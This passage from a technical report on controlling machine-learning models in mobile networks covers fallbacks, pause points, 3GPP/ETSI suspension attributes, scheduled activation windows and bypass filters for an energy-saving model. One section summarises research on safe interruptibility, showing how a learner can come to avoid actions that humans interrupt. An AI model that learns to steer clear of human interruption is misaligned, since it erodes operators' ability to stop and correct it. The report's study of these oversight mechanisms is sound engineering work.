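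The researchers then compared the learned controller with the best rule at each step and turned the differences into simple instructions to back off, push harder or leave the decision alone in a given state. The first round of these corrections closed 79–85% of the gap and slightly improved performance in normal conditions. Retraining the controllers on the difficult cases was a worse remedy because it often damaged their normal performance. The researchers compared Sage with three conventional methods because no one method is best in all conditions, which supports ETSI's approach of storing different fallbacks for different conditions.

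Stricter protection still involves a trade-off. *SafeSABR* (2026), a system for video over Starlink's satellite links, leaves safe quality choices alone and lowers an unsafe one to the highest level the link is forecast to support. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested a similar safeguard in a fixed form and in a form that adapts to risky conditions. With a learned controller called SABR, the adaptive form cut the share of sessions with severe stalls from 12.33% to 11.01%. It also intervened in 12.48% of decisions instead of 11.26%, and the overall quality score fell by about 1%. A network operator might accept that trade-off for coverage near a hospital and refuse it elsewhere.

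Some systems fall back on doing nothing. The agent in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), which responds to attacks on a network, takes no action when its confidence is too low, when the action would draw on a budget that is already used up, or when its risk estimates vary too much between possible actions. Training penalises the agent for each such override. This discourages needless fallbacks, but it could also teach the agent to be overconfident, since low confidence is one of the triggers. Inaction is also safe only if the present state is safe, which is not the case when cells are still off before the morning commute.

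### A fallback that nobody has run for a year

Suppose the energy-saving model has worked well for a year and the old timer has not run in that time. At 02:00 the forecast error passes the threshold for the third time, and the stored action starts the timer. The timer's list has 108 cells and omits the 12 that the network operator has added since. The timer might switch off a cell in a former office district where 400 people now live, or it might do nothing because its password for the management system expired in the spring.

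Much of the research assumes that the fallback works. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a learned controller with a fallback and lowers the trust placed in the learned controller over time. After t steps the trust is p × λ^t, where p is the initial trust and λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.99, trust halves in about 69 steps. The method therefore relies more and more on the fallback, but it requires one that already meets a formal condition. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a safety mechanism in simulated driving, lists as a limitation that its theory assumes a feasible fallback action. ETSI requires support for validating models after deployment, but its description of the fallback service includes no test of the stored actions.

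The best protection is to use the fallback regularly. If the timer controls a different 12 cells each night, each cell comes under it once in ten nights. A missing cell or an expired password then shows up within days, while the model still runs the rest of the city. The cells under the timer also serve as a comparison group for judging whether the model caused a fault. If the model saves 12% of the energy and the timer 8%, the average saving falls only from 12% to 11.6%.

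This rota does not test a handover of all 120 cells at once, which may overload the management system or make too many phones search for a new cell at the same time. Testing this requires an occasional full drill, on a quiet night with engineers on duty.

An expiry date for each stored fallback would help too. In *EnvelopeTC* (2026), a traffic-routing system, a central controller sends local agents a set of limits with a version number and a maximum age. When the limits are too old, the agents stop rerouting traffic and make only minor adjustments within the last valid limits. A network operator could likewise record when each fallback last passed a test and stop relying on any that haven't passed one within, say, three months.

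For an engineer already facing an untested timer at 02:00, the better choice is to leave the timer off and switch every cell on, a few at a time, because this depends on the fewest assumptions about the past year. It still requires an up-to-date list of cells and a working route for commands, both of which the network operator can check on any ordinary night.

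## Pausing and resuming the analysis

A pause halts work temporarily and keeps whatever is needed to continue from the same place. Deactivation may not, because 3GPP does not specify what information a deactivated inference function must keep. For example, an engineer might hear at 02:15 that some of the night's traffic measurements may be faulty. If the engineer pauses the energy-saving loop, checks the data for five minutes and resumes, the loop can still carry out the 02:15 action plan. Deactivating and reactivating the model instead may lose both the plan and the recent measurements on which the model's forecasts depend. Both pausing and deactivating leave the 40 cells that are already off as they are.

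ETSI's list of example controls includes "pause and restart" rather than "pause and resume". "Restart" could mean continuing with the old plan or starting again with new data, and these can lead to different commands.

### How a pause point works

ETSI's method is the pause point, a place in a closed loop, usually set at design time, where a flow can be halted until an authorised party resumes or stops it. In its 2021 specification on closed-loop automation, ETSI describes a management service for this purpose. In the example it would work as follows:

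1. The engineer's system, acting as the consumer, enables the pause point between decision and execution.
2. The decision stage publishes the 02:15 action plan. The software that carries messages between stages, which ETSI calls the integration fabric, intercepts the plan.
3. The fabric notifies the system that enabled the pause point and attaches the output of the last stage. For a pause after the analysis stage, this is the insight.
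4. The engineer reads the plan, can change it, and tells the loop to continue or stop.
5. If the answer is to continue, the fabric delivers the message it was holding to the execution stage.

ETSI offers the interception as one possible design. It recommends, but does not require, sending messages through the fabric, so a loop whose stages communicate directly needs another mechanism. If a vendor supplies the loop ready-made, the specification does not cover its internal connections.

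A consumer can also request that the loop pause as soon as possible, if the vendor supports this. The loop then halts at the next pause point it reaches. If the 02:15 plan has just passed the last pause point, its commands are still sent, and the pause takes effect up to 15 minutes later.

Stopping is less well defined than continuing. ETSI writes that the consumer may "completely stop further execution of the Closed Loop", but its table of capabilities for the service lists continuing and not stopping. A consumer could stop execution by letting a time limit expire or by deactivating the loop through a different service. It is also unclear whether a stop discards one plan or ends the whole loop. Discarding the 02:15 plan loses at most a few minutes of savings, since another plan follows at 02:30, but ending the loop leaves 40 cells off with nothing to switch them back on.

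### Where to place the pause

| Pause point | What waits there | What an engineer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between monitoring and analysis | Traffic measurements | Whether the data look sound | There is no forecast to inspect |
| Between analysis and decision | The forecast for each cell | Whether the forecast is believable | The engineer cannot yet see which cells would go off |
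| Between decision and execution | The action plan | Whether each change is safe | The plan may not include the reasons for it |

Only a pause before the analysis keeps the model from running. At the other two points, the model has already finished that round, and it may start the next one because ETSI allows several flows to run through a loop at once. An engineer who wants to save computing power or keep faulty data out of the model therefore needs a pause point before the analysis. Many products will not have one, because designers choose where to put pause points.

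For energy saving, pausing after the decision is usually the most useful. Any product that offers ETSI's service must let an authorised consumer read and update action plans, so the engineer could remove three doubtful cells from a plan and release the rest. The service provides no way to edit an insight, so an engineer who disagrees with a forecast can only let it through or stop it.

Pausing after the analysis stops a bad forecast earlier, but only in one loop. ETSI specifies that the insight does not go to the next stage "of that specific Closed Loop". If the load-balancing loop reads the same bad forecast from the shared store of knowledge, it can still act on it while the energy-saving loop waits. In the running example, this pause point may not exist, because the model produces the forecast and the proposed on or off state together.

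### When nobody answers

The engineer who enabled a pause point may be dealing with another fault when the notification arrives, so ETSI lets the consumer set a time limit and choose whether the loop continues or stops when the limit expires. Without this optional limit, a plan could wait indefinitely.

The "continue" setting lets the loop act unless somebody objects before the time limit, while "stop" lets it act only if somebody approves by then. If engineers answer 70% of notifications in time, the setting determines whether about seven of the night's 24 plans go ahead.

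The better choice depends on how often plans are harmful and how much harm they do. Let p be the chance that a plan is harmful, B the benefit of carrying out a sound plan, and H the cost of carrying out a harmful one. If nobody answers, continuing is better on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

Suppose a sound plan saves €4 of electricity and a harmful one costs €2,000 in lost service. Continuing is justified only if fewer than about one plan in 500 is harmful. A network operator that cannot show the rate is this low should choose "stop".

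"Continue" is the safer choice for plans that switch cells on, because carrying out an unnecessary plan wastes a little electricity, while stopping a necessary one at 05:15 leaves commuters without coverage. But ETSI attaches the choice to the pause point, not to the type of action, and one plan can switch some cells on and others off. The cleanest solution is for the vendor to send the two kinds of command in separate flows and put the pause point only on the flow that switches cells off. Otherwise, the network operator could use "stop" for most of the night and change to "continue" at about 04:30, before traffic starts to return.

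The limit also has to suit how often the loop produces a plan. With a new plan every 15 minutes, a limit of 40 minutes would leave two or three plans waiting at the same pause point. ETSI does not specify the order in which the loop should release them. If the 02:15 plan switches a cell off and the 02:30 plan switches it back on, releasing the 02:30 plan first leaves the cell off.

### Suspension in 3GPP

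In version 19.3.0 of 3GPP TS 28.105, ETSI includes optional attributes that let a consumer suspend the training, testing, loading or updating of a model, but apparently not its operation in the live network. The consumer suspends training by setting suspendProcess to TRUE and resumes it by setting the attribute to FALSE. The status is SUSPENDED in between. A process that has finished or is being cancelled can no longer be suspended.

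ETSI explains that FALSE resumes a suspended training process, but two sentences later it says that setting FALSE "has no observable result". This presumably means that FALSE has no effect on a process that is already running, but a developer who took the sentence literally would build a process that nobody could resume. Under the requirements, a producer "shall" allow a consumer to suspend and resume training, yet the attributes for doing so are optional in the data format.

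For inference, activationStatus has no suspended value, and no other attribute that TS 28.105 defines for the inference function represents a pause. The function also inherits general attributes from another 3GPP specification, and newer versions may add others, so a network operator would need to check both before concluding that 3GPP has no standard pause for inference.

The difference exists because training can take days, and losing half of it wastes a lot of work. The energy-saving model loses little by starting again, since it can repeat a forecast in moments. An engineer most wants to preserve the action plan and the state of the network, which are outside the inference function. In the meantime, a consumer can get much the same effect as pausing by leaving the function active and holding its outputs, or by deactivating and reactivating it if the vendor confirms that it keeps its recent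 data.

The core network has its own analytics function, the NWDAF, which supplies forecasts and statistics to other network software that subscribes to them. In May 2023 Huawei and Ericsson submitted a change request to 3GPP, *Support of analytics accuracy information for Nnwdaf_EventsSubscription API*, to add accuracy information to the subscription interface. 3GPP's Release 18 also appears to include signals for subscribers to pause and resume their use of the analytics. The NWDAF could send the pause signal when its predictions no longer match later measurements, and the resume signal once a retrained model does better.

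Such a signal pauses subscribers' use of the analysis, but the analysis itself continues. The function can therefore keep comparing its predictions with events, which it could not do if the model were deactivated. However, the pause depends on every subscriber obeying the signal. A subscriber that ignores it keeps using bad forecasts, and one that obeys it still has the settings it chose before the signal arrived. The function also has to detect its own inaccuracy, so an engineer who suspects an error that the accuracy figures miss still needs a separate control.

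### Data that has gone stale

When the consumer tells the loop to continue, the fabric in ETSI's example design forwards the same message it intercepted. If an engineer releases the 02:15 plan at 02:40, the loop acts on a forecast for a period that ended at 02:30.

The harm from a delay depends on how fast traffic changes. Suppose the plan switches off 40 empty cells, and each round 2% of the cells that are still empty begin to carry traffic. After k rounds, the plan would wrongly switch off an expected 40 × (1 − 0.98^k) cells, which is 0.8 after one round, about three after an hour and six after two hours. The 2% would be much higher around 05:00, so an hour's delay that does little harm in the middle of the night could cut off many people in the morning.

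The network operator can guard against executing an outdated plan by setting an expiry time. Inference outputs include a time stamp, and ETSI's action plans include a scheduled execution time, so the execution stage could reject any plan that is more than, say, 15 minutes late. ETSI also allows a pause notification to include a deadline for resuming the loop, from which the engineer would know how long the plan remains usable. In the energy-saving loop, the best response to an expired plan is to discard it and run the model again on new measurements.

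Other loops may also have acted during the pause. ETSI describes a check for conflicts between the action plans of different loops, based on the equipment they affect and their scheduled times. A late plan should go through this check again. For example, a plan that passed at 02:15 may be unsafe by 02:40 if the load-balancing loop has since moved phones into a cell that the plan will switch off.

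A pause in front of the model can leave gaps in its input. Suppose the model bases each forecast on the last eight measurements from a cell, covering two hours. If monitoring stops during a one-hour pause, half of those measurements are missing when the model resumes, and its forecasts may be poor until the gap is outside the two-hour window. Monitoring should therefore continue during the pause and save its measurements in the shared store. When the pause ends, the model should read the measurements it missed as history, without issuing a proposal for each missed round. Otherwise it could send four proposals in quick succession, three of them out of date.

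### Settings left half-changed

The execution stage may need several operations to carry out one decision. To switch a cell off safely, it might first raise the power of a neighbouring cell, then move the phones to it, and then switch off the transmitter. If the loop halts between these operations, the neighbour may be using extra power needlessly, or a cell may still be running with no phones connected.

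The order of the commands determines how much is left unfinished if execution halts partway, for example after the 70th of 120 commands (three for each of 40 cells).

| Order of commands | Finished cells | Half-changed cells | Untouched cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three commands for one cell, then the next cell | 23 | 1 | 16 |
| One type of command for all cells, then the next type | 0 | 40 | 0 |

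ETSI's pause points reduce this risk because the loop halts only at places its designers have chosen, even when the consumer asks for a pause as soon as possible. A pause point just before execution holds back the next plan and lets the current one finish. If execution takes so long that designers want a pause point inside it, they should place the point after all the commands for one cell and before those for the next.

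Pause points do not help when a failure interrupts execution, for instance when the management system loses its connection to a site. Sending command 71 as soon as the connection returns is risky, since an engineer may already have repaired the half-changed cell by hand. ETSI requires closed loops to log their actions, so the software can find out where it stopped. It should then read the current settings of the affected cells and decide for each one whether to finish the change or reverse it. Reversing a half-finished change is usually safer, because it restores coverage that people were already using.

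### Pauses and models that learn from results

A pause can also affect what a model learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If people often interrupt the software after a certain action, that action earns less reward, so the software may learn to avoid it and become worse at its task.

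Orseau and Armstrong showed that the effect depends on the learning method. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-term value of an action by adding the immediate reward r to the value of what comes next, multiplied by a number γ below 1:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose switching a cell off earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best next action is worth 5, but if an engineer pauses the loop, the cell keeps its current settings, which is worth 2. Q-learning estimates the value of switching off as 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, with or without the pause. Sarsa's estimate is 5.5 without a pause and 2.8 with one, so if engineers pause the loop half the time, it averages 4.15. If a milder action, such as lowering the cell's power, is worth 4.5 and never leads to a pause, Sarsa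 eventually rates it above switching off, while Q-learning still rates switching off higher.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can be interrupted safely in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too. Their result applies to long-run behavior and requires the software to keep exploring enough of its options despite the interruptions. It also requires an accurate log. If the log shows that the loop switched a cell off when in fact a pause kept it on, either method will credit the wrong action with the reward.

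El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the question to several learners in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Interrupting one learner changes the environment in which the others learn, so conditions that protect a single learner may not be enough. They showed that learners that ignore one another's actions can still be protected if they can detect interruptions and drop the affected observations. In a mobile network, this would mean sending the load-balancing model a signal when an engineer has paused the energy-saving loop.

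For now, the problem is limited in standard 3GPP systems. TS 28.105 describes an online mode of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns as it acts on the live network, but version 19.3.0 does not support it. The supported mode trains the model on a dataset of past conditions, actions and rewards. A pause cannot change such a model immediately, but it can distort the dataset for the next training run. The remedy is to record each pause and the action that actually followed, and to exclude rounds with unclear records.

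A pause may even help the energy-saving model in the example learn to forecast traffic. Cells that would have been switched off stay on, so the network operator can measure traffic that it would otherwise have missed. However, engineers tend to pause the loop on unusual nights, so the paused rounds are not a random sample.

### Whether a paused loop is still closed

Under 3GPP's definition, a loop that waits for a person is open, and an enabled pause point makes the loop wait. On a strict reading, the loop is therefore open while the pause point is enabled, even if it is closed before and after. Under the ZSM group's broader definition, the loop stays closed throughout.

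The strict reading fits a pause point that stops the analysis when time runs out, because no plan reaches the network without somebody's agreement. It fits less well when the pause point lets the analysis continue. If nobody responds all night, all 24 plans go through, and the only difference from an ordinary closed loop is that each plan takes effect a few minutes later. An operator that calls such a loop open because an engineer could have intervened gives a misleading account of who made the decisions.

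If the vendor supports it, a disabled pause point can still send notifications for logging. The loop does not wait for a reply, so it is closed under both definitions. To predict how an enabled pause point would work, a network operator can use these notifications to count how many plans would have waited and how many of those its night staff could have answered in time.

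## Scheduling a model for set times

Scheduling a model means permitting it in advance to run, or to act, during a set period. The model does not have to act in that period, so the energy-saving model may still leave every cell on all night. Suppose the network operator shortens this model's time window from 00:00–06:00 to 00:00–05:00, so that it stops before the first commuters set out at 05:15. The model runs a round every 15 minutes, so it now makes 2,400 decisions a night in 20 rounds, the last at 04:45.

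### Four things to schedule

A network operator can schedule when to run the analysis, when to act on its results, when to load or update the model, and when to have people supervise it. Each is scheduled for different reasons, so the hours should differ. The times below are invented.

| What the network operator schedules | Main reason | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Running the analysis | A model may be accurate only for the kind of traffic it learned from | The model learned from night-time data and runs from 00:00 to 05:00 |
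| Carrying out actions | A wrong action does more harm when more people are using the network | The loop may switch cells off only before 04:30, but may switch them on at any time |
| Loading or updating the model | Maintenance freezes, in which the network operator forbids changes | Engineers load new versions on weekdays from 10:00 to 15:00, and never in late December |
| Supervision | Engineers' working hours | An engineer is on duty from 23:30 to 06:30 |

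Loading a new version during the day gives engineers hours to test it before it controls any cells. The supervision window should extend well past 05:00, since a cell that the model wrongly left off may cause no complaints until traffic returns. Running the analysis for longer than the actions can also be useful. For example, if the model ran from 23:00 without acting, engineers could compare four rounds of forecasts with the measured traffic before midnight.

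Anyone who widens the analysis window needs to know which hours of data the model was trained on. ETSI TS 28.105 defines a description of the context in which each model should run, but the description's fields cover only the equipment that will use the model and the sources of its data, so the network operator has to record the suitable hours elsewhere.

### Schedules in the 3GPP documents

3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024), the Release 18 report TR 28.908, treats schedules as a type of activation. It proposes instant and schedule-based activation for both training and inference, and adds policy-based and gradual activation for inference. Schedule-based activation requires the consumer to supply a schedule and specify which of the model's capabilities it covers. The report does not define a format for the schedule and, as a study, is not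 meant for vendors to implement.

The October 2025 version of the specification, TS 28.105, has no separate schedule for inference. ETSI says that inference may start at a stated time or run at all times, but the inference function's only attribute that can hold a time is the optional activation scope. One of the scope's three forms is a list of time windows. After the producer accepts a training request, it decides when to start.

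It is less clear how to schedule loading and updating. The policy under which a producer may load a model by itself includes an activation scope, which can be a time window. However, ETSI describes this scope as the places or times for which inference is active. A window of 10:00 to 15:00 could therefore limit either when the producer loads the model or when the loaded model runs. If the window was meant for loading a night-time model, the second reading would keep that model from running at night. For updates, 3GPP's study suggested that a consumer might set the times when an update may take place. TS 28.105 instead has a deadline for completing the update, which doesn't prevent the producer from starting during a freeze.

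### Choosing both cells and hours

A network operator may want a model to be active at different hours in different districts, for example from 22:00 near empty offices but only from 01:00 near the stadium. ETSI allows only one kind of entry in an activation scope: cells or other objects, areas, or time windows. A consumer therefore cannot combine cells and hours in one scope. A policy has the same limit because it contains only one scope.

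In its 2024 study, 3GPP considered a more flexible option, an activation policy consisting of a sequence of pairs, each with a condition and the settings to apply. The settings could include both objects and a time window. TS 28.105 allows a similar combination for reinforcement learning. A training request can contain several scopes, so one can list cells and another the hours, though ETSI does not specify that the two apply together.

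There are three ways around the restriction for inference:

- The vendor can provide a separate inference function for each district, or for each base station, and the consumer can give each function its own window.
- The consumer can put the cells in the scope and use its own timer to write activationStatus at the right hours.
- The consumer can replace the list of cells at set times, with one list at 22:00 and a longer one at 01:00.

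The first option is the most robust because the scheduled hours still apply if the consumer's system fails during the night. With either of the other two, a failure at 04:00 would leave the model active into the morning.

The machine-readable definition of the scope also has a fault. In the version 19.3.0 file that Huawei reproduced in its change request, a scope must match exactly one of the three forms, but none of the forms requires its own field to be present. A message that contains only a list of cells therefore matches all three, so a strict checker would reject it, and would reject a valid list of time windows for the same reason. Many products may not check so strictly, but this is another reason to test the scope between two vendors' products before relying on it.

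A list of several windows is also easy to misread as a timetable. ETSI applies the same rule to windows as to cells, so inference starts with the first entry and extends to the others later. If the list is 02:00–04:00, 01:00–02:00 and 04:00–05:00, the model at first runs only in the two quietest hours and makes 960 decisions a night. A producer that treats the list as a timetable would run the model in all three windows from the first night, making 1,920 decisions. A network operator that wants a plain timetable should use a single window where it can.

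The consumer should also check whether a window repeats every night. TS 28.105 uses the time window format from another 3GPP specification. ETSI explains that the window for reinforcement learning may be a period within the day or a schedule, but it doesn't explain whether the same applies to the activation scope. If a product requires a start date and an end date, the consumer's system must write a new window every day.

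### What happens at 05:00

Suppose 40 cells are off when the window closes at 05:00. Closing the window stops inference and, as with any deactivation, leaves the cells as they are, so they stay off. Under the old window, the model was still running at 05:15 and could switch cells back on as commuters appeared. The network operator shortened the window as a precaution, but on its own the change makes morning service worse every day.

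A decision made just before the window ends can also take effect after it. Suppose the measurements for the 04:45 round arrive late, the model proposes at 04:59 to switch off another cell, and the command reaches the cell at 05:01. The loop has complied with the schedule because the inference took place inside the window. Checking the time stamp on the model's output would not catch this, because it shows 04:59. The execution stage has to compare the clock with the action window when it sends the command.

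Even a command sent at 04:59, in the model's last round, would be unwise if it switched a cell off. In earlier rounds the risk is small because the model reviews the decision 15 minutes later. After the last round, the cell stays off for an indefinite time. The model should therefore lose permission to switch cells off before it loses permission to switch them on.

It follows that a time window needs an exit procedure as well as an end time. The procedure has to restore a safe state while there is still time to correct failures:

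latest start = time when service must be ready − (number of batches × time per batch) − margin for retries

If up to 70 cells may be off, and the management system can switch on ten at a time in four minutes, the work takes seven batches, or 28 minutes. With 15 minutes for retries, the exit must begin by 04:32 to be ready for 05:15. The network operator could arrange it as follows:

1. At 04:30, the loop loses permission to switch cells off. The model keeps running and may still switch cells on.
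2. The management system switches on the cells that are still off, ten at a time, and finishes by about 04:58.
3. At 05:00, the window closes and inference stops.
4. The management system reads the state of every cell and alerts the engineer on duty to any that failed to restart.

This reduces savings somewhat in the last half hour. The operator could recover part of them by running the model until 06:00 and allowing it only to switch cells on, but would still need a procedure for the cells that remain off at the end.

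### Planned configurations

3GPP has a general tool for preparing such changes in advance. TS 28.572, which ETSI republished in April 2026, defines a planned configuration as a set of changes that a consumer stores alongside the current configuration. The changes do not affect the network until the consumer activates them, either immediately or through a trigger condition. The producer first validates the plan, for example by checking that the objects to be changed exist.

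A trigger condition is an expression that is either true or false, and it can have a start time and a stop time. Outside these times, the result counts as false. The producer activates the plan when the result changes from false to true, and does nothing when it changes back. If a network operator sets a start time of 00:00 and a stop time of 05:00 for a plan that activates the model, the model starts at midnight and is still running at noon, because the stop time only prevents the producer from activating the plan again.

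The exit therefore needs its own plan and trigger. A condition that is always true, with a start time of 04:30, would trigger the exit at that time, provided the product accepts such a condition and repeats it every night. In a simple version that omits the stage in which the model may only switch cells on, one plan would deactivate the model and a second would switch on the cells. ETSI lets a consumer put both plans in an ordered group, so that the model is deactivated first and cannot switch the cells off again.

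The plan for the cells should use ETSI's "best effort" mode. The alternative is atomic mode, in which either every change succeeds or the system undoes them all. This is useful when settings depend on one another, but here it would be dangerous, because if one base station were unreachable at 04:30, the system would switch all the other cells off again. The plan also has to leave out cells that engineers have taken out of service, since a technician may be working on the antenna.

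It may seem simpler to reverse the plan that started the model. On request, the producer can create what ETSI calls a fallback configuration, which returns the network to an earlier state. It comes in two types:

| Type | What it reverses | Result at the end of the night |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Only the changes in the activated plan | The model stops, but the cells it switched off stay off |
| Complete restore | Every configuration change since the plan's activation | The cells return to their midnight state, and the night's repairs and other changes disappear |

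Neither type suits a nightly exit. ETSI also does not allow a trigger condition to start a fallback configuration, so a person or the consumer's own software would have to request it each morning.

### Clock changes and New Year's Eve

In central Europe, clocks go forward from 02:00 to 03:00 on one night in March and back from 03:00 to 02:00 on one night in October. A window from 00:00 to 05:00 local time therefore lasts four hours on the March night and six on the October night, giving 16 and 24 rounds instead of 20. This does little harm in itself, but times between 02:00 and 03:00 also occur twice on the October night, which is a bigger problem. A plan made at the second 02:15 is half an hour newer than one made at the first 02:45, but software that compares local times would treat it as older and might discard it.

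Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) has no summer time, so using it solves this problem for time stamps, but it creates another for the window. In winter, 00:00 to 05:00 in central Europe is 23:00 to 04:00 UTC. If the network operator stores the window in UTC, it becomes 01:00 to 06:00 local time from March, and all summer the model could still be switching cells off up to 45 minutes after the first commuters set out. Time stamps should therefore be in UTC, but the window should be in local time because people's habits follow the local clock.

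On New Year's Eve, the window opens at one of the busiest moments of the year. The model may do well if its forecasts closely follow the latest measurements. But a model trained on ordinary nights could treat the fall in traffic after midnight as the usual quiet and switch off cells that people need at 02:00 to find a way home.

A network operator can prepare for this with a calendar of exceptions, for example by opening the window at 03:00 that night. The activation scope has no field for excluded dates, so the consumer's system must rewrite the window and later restore it. Deactivating the model by hand at 23:00 is less certain to work, because ETSI's definitions of activationStatus and the scope do not make clear whether a window that opens at midnight reactivates a function that an engineer has switched off.

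### Clock time or conditions

The alternative to a fixed window is to run the model whenever the network meets a condition, such as traffic staying below 10% of the daytime peak for an hour. For example, traffic might be this low from 00:00 to 05:00 on 250 ordinary nights a year, from 01:00 to 07:00 on 100 weekend and holiday nights, and from 03:00 to 06:00 on 15 nights with large events.

| Rule | Hours a year when the model may run | Of which busy |
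|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 00:00–05:00 | 1,825 | 145 |
| Low traffic at any hour | 1,895 | 0 |
| Low traffic within the fixed window | 1,680 | 0 |

On these figures, the condition alone is best, since it gives the model more hours than the window does and avoids all the busy ones. But the zeros are right only if low measured traffic means low demand. If a fault at 14:00 prevents phones from connecting, measured traffic drops sharply and the condition may hold. The model would then be allowed to switch cells off during an outage. Missing measurements recorded as zero would have the same effect.

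Requiring both the condition and the window gives the model 215 fewer hours than requiring the condition alone, a reduction of about 11%, but it prevents a false reading in the afternoon from starting the model. That benefit justifies the lost hours for a loop that can remove coverage, and the fixed hours also let the network operator plan its staffing. For a model that only produces reports, the condition alone may be enough.

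3GPP's policy format can combine thresholds with a time window. It is less clear whether planned configurations can do the same. ETSI writes that a trigger condition works on the current configuration, and that this configuration excludes data about the network's state, but its example is a performance measurement crossing a threshold. A network operator should therefore check that its product can use traffic measurements in trigger conditions. These conditions also need the same protection against repeated switching as fallback triggers. TS 28.572 provides it by letting a consumer require the result to stay true for a certain time or number of checks.

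Conditions may also apply to a whole loop. 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Rapporteur cleanup and corrections* (2025), a proposal by Nokia and Samsung for the specification on closed loops, includes a requirement that consumers be able to set the conditions that trigger a loop. It also lists trigger times among the possible sources of conflict between loops. Fixed windows make such conflicts more likely if engineers start every loop at midnight, and moving some start times by a few minutes is an easy precaution.

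A third approach keeps the model running but changes its goal by time of day. An example in 3GPP's 2024 study sets a target of energy consumption below 50% outside 08:00 to 17:59, with a priority of 0.1. The model can still adjust cells through the morning, so none stay off because an action window has closed. However, a goal does not prohibit any action. A model with a daytime goal of good coverage could still switch off a cell at noon if it wrongly forecast no traffic there, whereas a closed action window would block the command.

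## Filtering data so that some cases bypass the model

Bypass lets chosen data samples skip the model while the model handles the rest. It is narrower than a closed time window, which stops the model for every cell in its scope. On a concert night, the four cells beside the stadium might bypass the energy-saving model in all 24 rounds. The bypass would cover 96 of the night's 2,880 decisions, and the other 116 cells would still save energy.

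ETSI doesn't specify who selects the samples or what happens to them. If the loop drops a sample, it makes no decision about the corresponding cell, so a cell that was off stays off. Something else must therefore handle the samples that bypass the model, such as a fixed rule, another model or a person. For energy saving, the obvious choice is a rule that keeps the cell on, or switches it on if it is off.

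A network operator can have three grounds for letting a case bypass the model:

| Ground | When the check happens | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule fixed in advance | Before the model runs | The cell serves a hospital | Risks that nobody listed |
| Bad or unfamiliar input | Before the model runs | The cell has sent no measurements for half an hour | Ordinary-looking cases that the model gets wrong |
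| Low confidence in the output | After the model runs | The model proposes to switch a cell off with a score of 70 out of 100 | Confident mistakes |

A confidence check needs the model's output, so a case that fails it has not strictly bypassed the model. The loop discards that output and uses the fixed rule instead. This leaves the cell in the same state as a true bypass would, but the bad data has already reached the model, which matters if the model carries information from one round to the next.

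### Rules fixed in advance

A rule such as "never switch off a cell that serves a hospital" needs only a list of cells, with no detection. In 3GPP's interface, the natural place for the rule is the activation scope, where the consumer lists the cells in which inference may run and leaves out the hospital's cell. New cells then stay outside the model until somebody adds them, which is the safe default. If the scope lists areas instead, including the hospital's district also includes its cell, unless the boundary is drawn to exclude it.

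The list should also include the cells neighbouring the hospital's. If the model switches off two of them, their phones move to the hospital's cell and may overload it. Vendors should implement the rule without cutting off the measurements the model receives from any of these cells, since its forecasts for the rest of the district may depend on them.

The scope cannot include a condition on the data, such as "skip any cell with two missing measurements", so the vendor has to provide that kind of filter.

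### Bad and unfamiliar input

Bad input is data that describes the network incorrectly. ETSI's ZSM specification suggests checking for errors, missing data, implausible values and values in the wrong order. It proposes these checks to determine whether a model is adequate or the loop needs another one, but they work just as well on single samples. For example, software can reject a sample if a cell reports negative traffic or more connected phones than its equipment supports.

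ETSI explains in TS 28.105 that a model trained on clean data can rely on a few precise inputs without using overlapping measurements. If one of those inputs is wrong in the live network, the output may be far off even though other sources contain the right information. If the output feeds a second model, the error spreads.

The ZSM specification allows imputation, which fills gaps in the data with estimates, but this can hide the gaps from the input check. Suppose a cell beside the stadium stops reporting at 23:45 and the software fills the gap with the average for that hour over the past four weeks. The sample now looks like a quiet night, so it passes the check, and the model may switch the cell off with high confidence. To prevent this, the check has to run before imputation, or the imputed values have to be marked.

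Unfamiliar input is correct but unlike the training data. Checking each value separately may not reveal it. For example, 300 connected phones are normal at 18:00 but very odd at 03:00. A detector therefore has to compare the whole sample with the training samples, for instance by measuring its distance from the nearest group of them. A drift detector can make a similar comparison over days or weeks and wait for several alarms in a row, but a filter has to decide on one sample, so it will make more mistakes.

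Training data affects how often cases bypass the model. TS 28.105 lets a consumer request training with or without extreme values. Leaving them out may improve forecasts for ordinary nights, but New Year's Eve traffic then falls outside the training data, so the network operator should expect more bypasses.

### Chow's rule

Even with sound input, the output may be too uncertain to act on. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), a paper on classifiers that can decline to answer, traces the cost-based treatment of this "reject option" to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Let p be the probability that the model's proposed action is right, W the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a bypass. If a right action costs nothing, acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. The loop should therefore act only when

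(1 − p) × W < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R / W.

If a wrong action costs 10 and a bypass costs 0.5, the threshold for p, the probability that the action is correct, is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. At p = 0.97, acting costs 0.3 on average, which is less than a bypass. At p = 0.90, it costs 1, twice as much as a bypass. No other rule that uses the same probabilities has a lower average cost, because this one picks the option with the lower average cost in every case.

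The threshold depends on the cell. If wrongly switching off the hospital's cell costs 1,000, the model's probability must be above 0.9995, which allows fewer than one mistake in 2,000. The network operator would have to observe many thousands of such cases to check that the model is that accurate. A fixed rule that excludes the cell is simpler and saves almost as much electricity.

ETSI's ZSM specification cites reject-option classification as a way to avoid discrimination, based on a 2012 paper by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang. ETSI describes models that change some of their answers, for instance where confidence is low, so that disadvantaged groups get favourable outcomes. The model still answers every case, whereas under Chow's rule the uncertain cases go elsewhere. A product that supports the fairness method therefore does not necessarily support bypass.

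### Coverage and error

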